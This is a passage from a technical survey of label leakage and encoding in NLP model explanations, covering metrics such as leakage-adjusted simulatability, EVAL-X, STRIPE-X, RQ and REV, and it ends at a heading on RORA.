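Some researchers would read 97.67% as a success. For *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built a pipeline that extracts a snippet from a document and trains a separate classifier on the snippets alone. They call the snippet a faithful explanation because the classifier had no other text to use. Such a pipeline needs explanations to be sufficient, which means that the label is as predictable from the explanation as from the whole input. With $X$ for the input, $R$ for the explanation and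 $Y$ for the label, the condition is

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X).$$

High accuracy from the explanation alone is what this condition asks for. It is also the usual evidence of leakage.

The conflict arises because a good argument makes its conclusion predictable. For the horse question, the dataset supplies the facts that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses. A reader who accepts both can work out the answer. The explanation "The answer is True" also makes the answer fully predictable, so any score based only on how well a reader recovers the label must be the same for both explanations.

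A reader who doubts the answer can look up whether people ride horses, or object that riding a horse takes training, but has nothing to check when the explanation only restates the answer.

Low recoverability is also a poor test of an explanation's worth. An explanation can supply the one fact a reader was missing and still be of little use to someone who hasn't seen the question. The gains from adding the question in CoS-E therefore support Wiegreffe and colleagues' objection to strict pipelines.

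Hase and colleagues conclude that leakage does not make an explanation bad. They expect most explanations to leak the label, and they care whether the content helps an observer once the leak is accounted for. Jiang and colleagues are stricter. They object that scores based on recovering the label measure how easily a model can use the information in an explanation, which doesn't indicate the explanation's quality. In their view, the best explanation supports its answer through some mechanism, such as a chain of deductions, and only the part that doesn't leak the label should count.

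The stricter view is difficult to apply because that part is hard to find. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leaky and informative content are deeply entangled in ordinary sentences. In the e-SNLI explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", the last clause restates the contradiction. Cutting it leaves "Holds a stick implies using hands", which has the form of an explanation for entailment. Cutting the paraphrase of "exhaustion" from the marathon sentence leaves a condition with no conclusion. Hase and colleagues' position is easier to defend because they treat a leak as a reason to look at what else the explanation contains.

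### Training a model to depend on the label

Some developers deliberately strengthen the link between label and explanation. If a model would write the same explanation whichever label it chose, the explanation can't be its reason for choosing that label. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) address this problem with masked label regularization in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*.

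They apply it to a model in rationalizing mode, with input $x$, label $y$ and explanation $e$. The model first learns to predict the explanation in the usual way. The developers then replace the label with mask tokens, which carry no information, and train the model to be as uncertain as possible about each word of the explanation. The combined loss for one example is

$$L = -\log p(e \mid x, y) - \lambda\, H(e \mid x, \text{mask}).$$

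Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when every possible next word is equally likely. The minus sign means greater uncertainty reduces the loss. Veerubhotla and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.0001.

They used the technique in a system with two teachers, one that predicts labels and one that writes explanations. A student model then learned both tasks from the teachers' outputs. To test the technique, the researchers gave the student each possible label for the same input and counted how often all the explanations differed. Averaged over three datasets, the share of inputs for which they all differed rose from 78.4% without the extra loss to 88.7% with it. The largest gain, from 54.8% to 74.7%, was on ComVE, where the task is to spot the nonsensical statement in a pair. In one e-SNLI example, the student trained without the loss wrote the same explanation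 for neutral and for contradiction, although it fitted only contradiction. The student trained with the loss wrote an explanation for neutral that fitted the label.

Faithful explanations must differ between labels, but explanations that differ are very easy to produce. A model that wrote "The answer is neutral" or "The answer is contradiction" would score 100% on this test. Verbatim leakage, where the explanation states the label, is the most complete form of dependence on a label, and the loss does not distinguish it from a label-specific reason. The loss also discourages useful content that doesn't depend on the label. For example, a fair explanation of whether a person could ride a horse might mention that horses are bigger than people, whatever the answer is, and a model can predict that fact from the question alone.

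Veerubhotla and colleagues also measured how much the student's explanations helped a second trained model predict the student's labels, compared with seeing only the input. The average gain was 7.62 points without the extra loss and 7.88 with it, but on e-SNLI the gain fell from 6.01 to 4.54. The extra loss therefore made explanations more distinct without making them much more informative to the second model. The researchers suggest that e-SNLI may overlap with tasks on which T5 had already trained, in which case explanations would add less.

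### When the choice of words is the code

Even an extractive explanation, which contains only words from the input, can leak the label through the choice of those words.

Suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of two restaurant reviews: "The food was hot, and the waiter was kind." and "The food was cold, and the waiter was rude." A model called the selector reads the whole review and passes one word or punctuation mark to a second model, the predictor, which has to say whether the review is positive. If the selector passes the full stop for positive reviews and the comma for negative ones, the predictor can learn the code and be right every time. But both reviews contain both marks, in the same places, so

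$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{selector chose the full stop}) = 1,$$

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{review has a full stop there}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The predictor used only the full stop, so the pipeline meets the standard for faithfulness by construction. But the selector determined the label from "hot" and "kind", and left both words out of the explanation.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration and illustrate it with a similar punctuation code. It can arise whenever developers train a selector and a predictor together, because both models benefit from any code that conveys the label. They found partial degeneration in beer reviews. One negative review described a cloudy beer that looked like swamp water, with "no head, no lacing". A selector given a predicted label chose a full stop, the word "looks" and "no" twice.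 Giving the selector the label, which is the extractive counterpart of rationalizing mode, makes degeneration more likely because the selector then only has to encode that label.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, gave an extreme example of such a code. They trained an existing method called L2X to classify handwritten digits while passing the predictor only one pixel, and it was 96.0% accurate. A single pixel can't show which digit a person wrote, but each image has 784 pixels, so a different one can be assigned to each of the ten digits. They also proved that the best solution selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalises each selected feature.

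### Tests for encoded labels

One test looks at what the selector left behind. Yu and colleagues train a third model, the complement predictor, to recover the label from the unselected words, and they train the selector to make it fail. With $R^c$ for the unselected words and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty about the label, their condition is

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \geq H(Y \mid R) + h$$

for some constant $h$. The restaurant code violates it, because "hot" and "kind" are still there for the complement predictor to use. In the beer review, the selector trained this way chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

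Researchers often use a version that takes less computation, called comprehensiveness, which measures how much the original model's confidence falls when they delete the explanation from the input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found that this measure is easy to manipulate. They added a component to the model that detects when words are missing from an input and changes the model's confidence only then. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method, while the predictions and highlighted words for intact reviews stayed the same. With the added component, even random highlights scored 0.65.

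Jethani and colleagues devised a test, EVAL-X, that judges the selected values with an independent model. They train this evaluator on inputs with randomly hidden features, so the choice of features is unrelated to the label. The evaluator can learn what a pixel's value indicates about the digit, but not what the selector's choice of that pixel indicates. An evaluator trained on the selector's own masked images would have learned both. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of the one-pixel explanations fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

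Some of these tests fail to detect a subtler kind of encoding, in which the selected features are relevant but the selection leaves out what made them relevant. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that determined which image to show.

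Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers this case as well as the punctuation code. Let $v$ be a set of input positions, $x_v$ the values found there, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. An explanation method is encoding if, with some positive probability, it produces explanations for which

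$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, someone who already knows the selected values $a$ would learn more about the label $y$ if told that the selector chose them. In the restaurant example, that information raises the probability of a positive review from ½ to 1.

A small example from the same paper shows what the different tests detect. Three fair coins give the values $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An encoding selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, and never shows $c$. Anyone who knows this rule can predict the label with 90% accuracy, while someone who knows only the value of $a$ can reach 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. The complement test doesn't detect the encoding, because the two coins left after removing the selected one don't help predict the label.

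The table shows how EVAL-X would score four explanation methods in this example, by accuracy and by the average log probability it gives to the correct label. Higher is better in every column.

| Coins shown | Encoding? | Accuracy | Log probability | With a penalty for encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and whichever of $a$ and $b$ it points to | No | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that $c$ points to | Yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
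| Always $a$ | No | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The log-probability column illustrates two results that Puli and colleagues prove. The method with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But an encoding method can still outscore non-encoding methods that reveal less, and it can get the highest score of all if explanations are limited to one feature, as they often are when researchers want them short. Hsia and colleagues had reported that simple encoding schemes reach optimal EVAL-X scores, which seems to contradict the first result. The accuracy column suggests that both may be right, because Hsia and colleagues consider EVAL-X as a measure of accuracy and ranking quality, and the encoding method ties with the complete explanation on accuracy.

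The last column shows STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose as a remedy. They subtract a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected values. This information is zero exactly when a method does not encode. In the coin example it is about 0.10, and with their weight of 20 the penalty is about 2.04, which puts the encoding method below all the others. In practice, researchers must estimate the probabilities with trained models, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can produce wrong scores.

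Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. The inputs were short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and told it to select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film and omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the threshold for encoding in this task. They point out that a smaller model trained on such explanations could learn to ignore the words that decided the answer.

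As Puli and colleagues use the terms, encoding differs from label leakage in where the label comes from. Leakage concerns explanation methods given the observed label as well as the input, while a selector that encodes may have inferred the label from the input. Their definition of encoding doesn't yet cover free-text explanations, although these can carry a label in much the same way. "Does not imply" signals the neutral label in e-SNLI whatever nouns surround it, just as selecting the full stop signals a positive review. A researcher can compare what the full stop indicates with and without being selected, but can't do the same for a free-text explanation, whose words are there only because a writer chose them.

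## How does leakage-adjusted simulatability measure an explanation?

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to measure how much a free-text explanation helps an observer, after accounting for the answer it gives away. They compare the observer's predictions with and without the explanation, separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't.

### Predicting a model's output

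A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer, called the simulator, can predict its outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed an experiment called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. If a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion", the simulator succeeds by predicting "indigestion".

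The obvious score is the share of outputs that the simulator predicts correctly. With $x_i$ for an input, $\hat{y}_i$ for the task model's output and $\hat{e}_i$ for its explanation, this is

$$\text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i]$ equals 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

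A simulator can do well on this score even if the explanations are worthless, because it may be able to guess the output from the input alone. The T5 models in this study answered about 88% of SNLI items correctly, so anyone who is good at the task can predict most of their outputs. The explanation may also state the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) had already noted in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanation methods make forward simulation trivial in this way. LIME, for example, estimates how much each part of the input mattered, but it also gives a predicted probability, from which people can usually tell what the model will answer.

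### Separating the leak from the content

In Hase and colleagues' causal diagram, the simulator's success depends on the input $x$, the explanation's semantic content $\hat{e}_z$, and whether the explanation leaks the output, written $\hat{e}_{\hat{y}}$.

$$x \longrightarrow \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}] \longleftarrow \hat{e}_z \qquad\qquad \hat{e}_{\hat{y}} \longrightarrow \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}]$$

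Leakage-adjusted simulatability is meant to measure only the effect of the explanation's content. To remove the effect of the input, it subtracts the simulator's success without the explanation, $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$. To remove the effect of leakage, it compares only cases with the same level of leakage, a standard technique in causal statistics.

They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. This gives each example an indicator $k_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid \hat{e}_i]$, which is 1 for leaking and 0 for non-leaking. Let $g_i$ be the gain on one example, which is the simulator's success with the explanation minus its success without it. With $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking examples, the score is

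$$\text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i:\,k_i = 1} g_i,$$

$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{i:\,k_i = 0} g_i,$$

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

Each example contributes 1, 0 or −1. The sentence about exhausted marathon runners scores 1, because the simulator predicted "exhaustion" only when given it. The explanation "being able to use" scores −1, because the simulator predicted "economic boom" from the question alone but changed its answer when given the explanation.

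### What a small group can do

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak. The table gives invented results for the simulator.

| Explanations | Number | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 90 | 81 | +10 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 4 | 6 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 94 | 87 | +7 points |

Raw accuracy rises by 7 points when the simulator sees the explanations. But LAS is the unweighted average of +10 and −20, which is −5 points, so by this measure the explanations hurt the simulator more than they help it.

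Hase and colleagues weight the two groups equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate. In the example, each non-leaking explanation can therefore move LAS by 5 points, and each leaking one by about 0.6. If the simulator had been right on two more of the ten non-leaking items, LAS would have been +5. The adjustment comes entirely from the equal weights, since weighting the groups by size would give the raw gain of 7 points.

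A leakage rate of 90% is realistic, since it falls between Hase and colleagues' estimates for human explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI. Real test sets are larger, so each item affects the score less. At 85% leakage, their 950 CoS-E test items would include about 140 non-leaking ones, each worth about a third of a point.

### Training the simulator

Ideally, people would act as the simulators, but LAS needs three predictions for every example, so Hase and colleagues used the base version of T5. They trained a separate simulator for each source of explanations, and each learned to predict the task model's outputs, not the gold labels.

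One simulator has to work with the input and explanation together, the input alone, and the explanation alone, so the researchers removed the whole input or the whole explanation from randomly chosen training examples. Without this step, the simulators relied too heavily on explanations and, when given only the input, did worse than models trained on inputs alone. That weak baseline would have inflated LAS by making explanations look more helpful than they were.

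For e-SNLI, the simulator's training mix was 40% input with explanation, 40% input alone and 20% explanation alone. For CoS-E, it was 50% input with explanation and 50% input alone. The researchers chose the mix with the best combined accuracy on input alone and explanation alone, provided accuracy with both together stayed within one point of the best. The CoS-E simulator therefore never trained on explanations alone, so the leakage test may have missed some leaks.

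### Scores for people and four kinds of model

Hase and colleagues scored human explanations and their own four designs, which used either one or two models in either reasoning or rationalizing mode. They used version 1.0 of CoS-E and, to save computing time, a tenth of the e-SNLI training data. For human explanations, the simulator's target was the human label. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and the simulator's raw accuracy when it had both the input and the explanation.

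| Source of explanations | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Two models, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Two models, rationalizing | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |
| One model, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
| One model, rationalizing | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |

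Human explanations helped the simulator on both datasets, and explanations from the two-model rationalizing design helped about as much. Hase and colleagues caution that this similarity applies only to the explanations' effect on the simulator, and that scores can't be compared across datasets because they depend on how hard the task is.

BLEU did not reflect these differences. On e-SNLI, all four designs had BLEU scores between 19.4 and 20.9, and the design with a LAS of −15.83 scored slightly higher than the one with a LAS of 4.34. The simulator's raw accuracy did not track LAS either. On CoS-E, it was highest with explanations from the one-model rationalizing design, which had a negative LAS.

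Rationalizing designs scored higher than their reasoning counterparts on both datasets, but the reason depended on whether the design used one model or two. With a single model in reasoning mode, non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. For example, the model might answer "have fun" but generate an explanation about how good hamburgers taste. With two models in series in reasoning mode, explanations tended to leak on items where the simulator could already predict the output from the input, so the leak added little.

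Giving the writer a label also makes it easier to leak that label. With the one-model rationalizing design, the simulator failed on only about 3 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test items, which suggests that nearly all of the explanations revealed the output. The non-leaking group must then have been tiny, so the score is uncertain. On a different portion of e-SNLI, the same design scored 2.70 ± 8.59. The comparison between rationalizing and reasoning is more reliable. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random seeds, and rationalizing scored higher every time, on both datasets and with either one model or two.

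### How well T5 stands in for a person

To check the T5 simulators, the study's first three authors did the simulators' task themselves for 600 examples. The examples came from both datasets and included human explanations and explanations from the two-model rationalizing design. For each example, one person saw only the input, another only the explanation, and the third both, for a total of 1,800 answers. Unlike T5, the three people had no training period.

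The researchers agreed with T5 about leakage on 468 of the 600 examples, and the rank correlation was 0.53. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures give the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) Most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. In 87 cases only the researchers could recover the output from the explanation, and in 45 cases only T5 could.

The rank correlation between T5's and the researchers' LAS scores on single examples was only 0.29. When T5 gave an explanation a score of 1, the researchers' score was also 1 in 31% of cases and 0 in 65%. When T5's score was −1, the researchers' score was 0 about as often. People could sometimes predict the output without an explanation when T5 couldn't, and some explanations that led T5 to a wrong prediction did not mislead them.

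For example, one question says that John buys a new water hose and finds his old one near his car, and asks whether this was in a garden shed, a hardware store or a garage. The model's explanation was "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses." It scored 1 with T5 as the simulator, because T5 predicted the model's answer only when given the explanation. It scored 0 with a human simulator, presumably because the mention of the car was enough to predict "garage" without the explanation.

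The researchers were an imperfect standard, since they predicted human labels correctly only about 70% of the time on e-SNLI and 72% on CoS-E. They predicted human labels better than T5 did, but T5 predicted model outputs better, by an average of about 13 points. Hase and colleagues call this difference pragmatic drift. T5 simulators learn the writing habits of the model they simulate, so they can use cues that would mean little to a person.

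The correlation of 0.53 supports using T5 to estimate leakage across a large dataset. But the correlation of 0.29 is too weak for the LAS of a single explanation to be a reliable guide to whether it would help a person.

### What the crowd preferred

Hase and colleagues also asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate explanations from 1 to 5. They drew 200 examples from each dataset and showed each with five unlabelled explanations in random order, one from a person and one from each design. They collected three responses per example, then discarded those from workers who gave high ratings to explanations that contradicted their own answers. That left 902 of 1,200 responses.

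The table gives the average rating, grouped by T5's verdict on leakage and by LAS.

| Explanations | LAS of −1 | LAS of 0 | LAS of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CoS-E, non-leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| e-SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| e-SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Ratings did not rise with LAS. In every row, explanations that made no difference to the simulator got higher ratings than those that helped it. But leaking explanations got higher ratings than non-leaking ones at every level of LAS. The gaps are small, and the averages for −1 and 1 are imprecise because few examples had those scores.

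On both datasets, the best predictor of ratings in a regression was leakage, meaning whether T5 could recover the output from the explanation alone. This result depends on the statistical model, because plain average ratings varied more with whether T5 was right given both the input and the explanation (by 0.26 on CoS-E) than with leakage (by 0.14).

The instructions may have encouraged the preference for leaks. Workers were told to give low ratings to explanations that repeat only the question or only the answer. But one example of a good explanation, for a question about how to have fun alone, just combined the two: "friend's house is where you can have fun by yourself." The reason given for calling it good was that anyone who believed it would pick "friend's house", but anyone who believed a vacuous explanation would also pick the answer it contains.

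Hase and colleagues suggest that collecting ratings free of this influence may require a highly controlled setting. Developers who use ordinary ratings to choose explanations for training will tend to favour those that reveal the answer.

### The leak stays in the score

LAS compares how well the simulator does with an explanation and without one. In the leaking group, the simulator has the answer only when it sees the explanation, so the leak alone can produce a gain. Controlling for leakage would require comparing two explanations that leak equally but differ in content.

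In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The human explanation for the neutral label was "You can not infer they are at church." This restates the label without giving a reason, such as that a priest can do this elsewhere. It still got the highest score, 1, from both T5 and the human simulator.

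Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging the two groups solves the problem. They point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because the formula then divides by $n_0 = 0$. They add that the score is high if all but one of the explanations leak trivially.

That score depends heavily on the one explanation that doesn't state the answer. Suppose the other 99 of 100 explanations do, and the simulator could have guessed 69 of those 99 outputs from the input alone. $\text{LAS}_1$ is then about 30 points. If the last explanation makes no difference to the simulator, LAS is about 15, slightly above the human score on CoS-E. If it misleads the simulator, LAS is about −35, and if it helps, LAS is about 65.

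Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a similar problem in trained models. They used a version of e-SNLI that replaces the written premise with an image. When the explanation writer received the image, the hypothesis and the label, its explanations scored 4.7 LAS points. When it received only the label, they scored 6.8. The difference is small and reported without a confidence interval, but the score should have dropped sharply, because the writer had no access to the example it was explaining.

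### Lucky guesses and good arguments

The leakage indicator only records whether the simulator guessed correctly from the explanation alone, so a lucky guess counts as a leak. An explanation is classed as non-leaking when the simulator guesses wrong. Some of these explanations are neutral, but others, such as "being able to use", point to a wrong answer. Misleading explanations therefore tend to end up in the non-leaking group, where each one counts most. This probably contributed to the very low scores of the one-model reasoning design, since Hase and colleagues traced those scores to misleading explanations in that group.

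LAS also has trouble with good arguments, which count as leaking because they make their conclusions predictable. The causal diagram treats content and leakage as separate causes of the simulator's success, but here the content produces the leak. Grouping explanations by leakage therefore sorts them partly by the quality that LAS is supposed to measure. Hase and colleagues can reply that they don't regard leaks as faults and that the leaking group supplies half the score. But within that group, a good argument scores no higher than "The answer is True".

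They did test whether the yes-or-no indicator distorts the results. T5's probabilities clustered just above the level of random guessing, so the researchers first rescaled them to match how often T5 was right. They then sorted explanations into between 2 and 100 evenly spaced bins, according to the probability that T5 gave to the output after reading only the explanation. LAS typically changed by less than a point, and the ranking of the methods almost always stayed the same. With infinitely many bins, the score becomes

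$$\text{LAS} = \int_0^1 \Delta(p)\, dp,$$

where $\Delta(p)$ is the average gain from explanations with leakage probability $p$.

This partly addresses the worry about lucky guesses, because an uninformative explanation should get a middling leakage probability instead of counting as a full leak. It doesn't address the other objections. The comparison in every bin is still between having an explanation and having none, and a well-argued explanation can have the same leakage probability as one that states the answer.

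### Changing the simulator

Sia and colleagues note that a score based on a separate model can change when that model changes, even if the task model and its explanations stay the same. In Hase and colleagues' own checks on e-SNLI, human explanations scored 4.31 ± 1.97 with T5 as the simulator but −1.09 ± 2.69 with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, so whether the explanations seemed to help depended on the simulator. The two-model rationalizing design still had the highest average with RoBERTa, at 4.74, but its interval of ± 9.68 makes that result almost uninformative.

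Retraining with new random seeds usually preserved the order of the methods, but some scores changed substantially. One-model reasoning on e-SNLI scored −15.83 with the original seed and −5.55 and −4.66 with the other two. On CoS-E, scores for one-model rationalizing ranged from −1.31 to 6.33, a wider spread than the method's confidence interval suggests. Scores for human explanations on CoS-E varied less, from 14.73 to 16.16.

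Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, added increasing noise to a task model's input, which made both its labels and its explanations worse. LAS responded less to the noise than two other metrics did. The researchers suggest that the simulator, which was trained on the task model's own outputs, had overfitted to the faulty pairs of labels and explanations.

They also found scores of zero hard to interpret. If the simulator could already predict the output, LAS is zero whether or not the explanation supports the answer. They scored 250 explanations GPT-3 had written for gold labels in CommonsenseQA, and 56% got a zero. The better a simulator is at the task, the more zeros it will give.

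Researchers still use LAS, including for explanations from large language models, as in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the trained simulator but gives it only highlighted parts of the input at test time, not free-text explanations, on the grounds that highlights add no information. As the restaurant reviews show, however, the choice of which words to highlight can reveal the label.

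Language models have also served as the simulator. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested four of them with a different procedure. The simulator first reads examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new inputs without explanations. The classifier gets half of the new inputs wrong, so a simulator that always gave the gold label would score 50%.

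Simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about its behaviour. Explanations usually added little. Three simulators improved slightly with them, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse. All four had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently.

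Researchers can stop a simulator from solving the task itself by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that says only which real class each label stands for, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every other explanation method of its type. They recommend including such a baseline in every test of this kind to show how high a score leakage alone can produce.

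## Do later metrics separate information from leakage?

LAS gives a sound argument and "The answer is True" the same score if both lead the simulator to the right output. Researchers have since proposed several other metrics, which differ mainly in the label they predict and in what they compare the explanation with.

### Scoring against the gold label

The simplest is rationale quality (RQ), from Wiegreffe and colleagues. They train one T5 model to predict the gold label from the input, and another to predict it from the input and a human explanation. They then give the second model the explanation they want to score, and subtract the first model's accuracy from the second's. With $y_i^*$ for the gold label,

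$$\text{RQ} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathbb{1}[y_i^* \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[y_i^* \mid x_i] \right).$$

RQ is the gain used in LAS, but with the gold label in place of the predicted one and without separate groups for leaking and non-leaking explanations. It therefore controls for what can be predicted from the input alone, but not for leakage. One of the researchers scored 60 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them. This supports using T5 in place of a human reader but doesn't rule out leakage, since a human can also get the answer from a leaking explanation.

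The choice of label matters when the model is wrong. If a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion", an explanation supporting that answer helps a simulator predict the model's output. Under RQ, the same explanation scores −1 if it leads the second T5 to switch from "have fun" to "indigestion". Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low RQ can mean either that the explanations are poor or that the model explained wrong answers, so the negative scores they found for generated explanations are hard to interpret.

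Scoring an explanation against the gold label shows whether it would help someone do the task. Scoring it against the predicted label shows whether it matches the model's answer, but neither score shows how the model reached that answer.

### Information that a model can use

Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when a prediction changes. An explanation that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.55 to 0.95 does not change RQ. When Chen and colleagues scored the 250 GPT-3 explanations, 60% got an RQ of zero.

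Two later metrics, REV and RORA, use probabilities instead. Both rely on conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, a measure that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and Hewitt and colleagues extended in 2021. Ordinary information theory measures how much a text reveals to a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted explanation is as informative as the original. $\mathcal{V}$-information counts only what a given class of models, called $\mathcal{V}$, can extract, so encryption reduces it. The conditional version counts only what the explanation adds to what the models already have, such as the question.

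Let $C$ be what the models already have, $R$ the explanation and $Y$ the label. The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best model in the class:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[c](y)\right].$$

The conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information is the reduction in uncertainty when the models also get the explanation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C, R).$$

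In practice, researchers train one model with the explanation and one without, then compare their losses on new examples. If the models give the right label a probability of 0.9 with the explanation and 0.5 without it, the explanation's score for that example is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about 0.59 with natural logarithms.

An explanation such as "The answer is True" is easy for a model to use, so it would score highly on this measure too. REV and RORA each add a way to discount this leakage.

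### A vacuous sentence as the baseline

Chen and colleagues' metric, REV, compares an explanation with a vacuous one, which only restates the input and the label. For example, one question asks where personal mushrooms can stay fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". A trained model combines the question and answer into the vacuous explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For natural language inference, the researchers use a template such as "premise implies hypothesis", then paraphrase the result so that the evaluating models can't simply learn the template.

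They train two T5 models on gold labels and human explanations. The model $g'$ receives only the vacuous sentence $b$, and $g$ receives the explanation $r$ as well. For a label $y$, the score is

$$\text{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

An explanation that only restates the answer should score about zero, because $b$ already contains the answer. A supporting fact should score above zero, and an explanation that points to another answer below zero. Because $y$ is whichever label the explanation was written for, a good case for a wrong answer can also score above zero.

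On ECQA, vacuous explanations scored high on LAS and RQ but low on REV. Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate human explanations and those of three T5 systems on 230 examples. Raters ranked the human explanations highest, followed by those from the system given the gold label, the one that predicted a label before explaining it, and the one that explained before predicting. REV produced the same order, while LAS and RQ put the explain-first system above the label-first one. On the GPT-3 explanations, the sign of REV matched human judgements of whether the explanation supported the label about 80% of the time.

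REV does not measure whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model. LaMDA was less accurate than GPT-3 (59% against 77%) but had a higher average REV score (0.99 against 0.92). Both models' explanations mostly supported the answers given, right or wrong. An explanation can also score well by supporting its answer with a false claim, because REV does not measure factual accuracy.

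The vacuous baseline also limits the score. Since $\log g[r,b](y)$ can't exceed zero, REV can't exceed $-\log g'[b](y)$. If the first evaluator gives the label a probability of 0.95 after reading the vacuous sentence, even a perfect explanation scores only 0.05. Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E 1.11 and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the e-SNLI result to formulaic explanations. This limit may also be part of the reason, since their vacuous sentence for one e-SNLI item, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", already reveals the entailment label. Jiang and colleagues object more generally that REV stops working when the vacuous sentence determines the label.

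They also found that an explanation that only repeated the question scored 0.436 on REV, more than the 0.284 they obtained for ECQA's human explanations. The evaluator isn't given the question, so it has to work out which part of the vacuous sentence is the answer. Repeating the question probably helps because the answer is the part of that sentence missing from the question, even though the repetition would tell a person who had already read the question nothing new.

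### How RORA makes an evaluator ignore the leak

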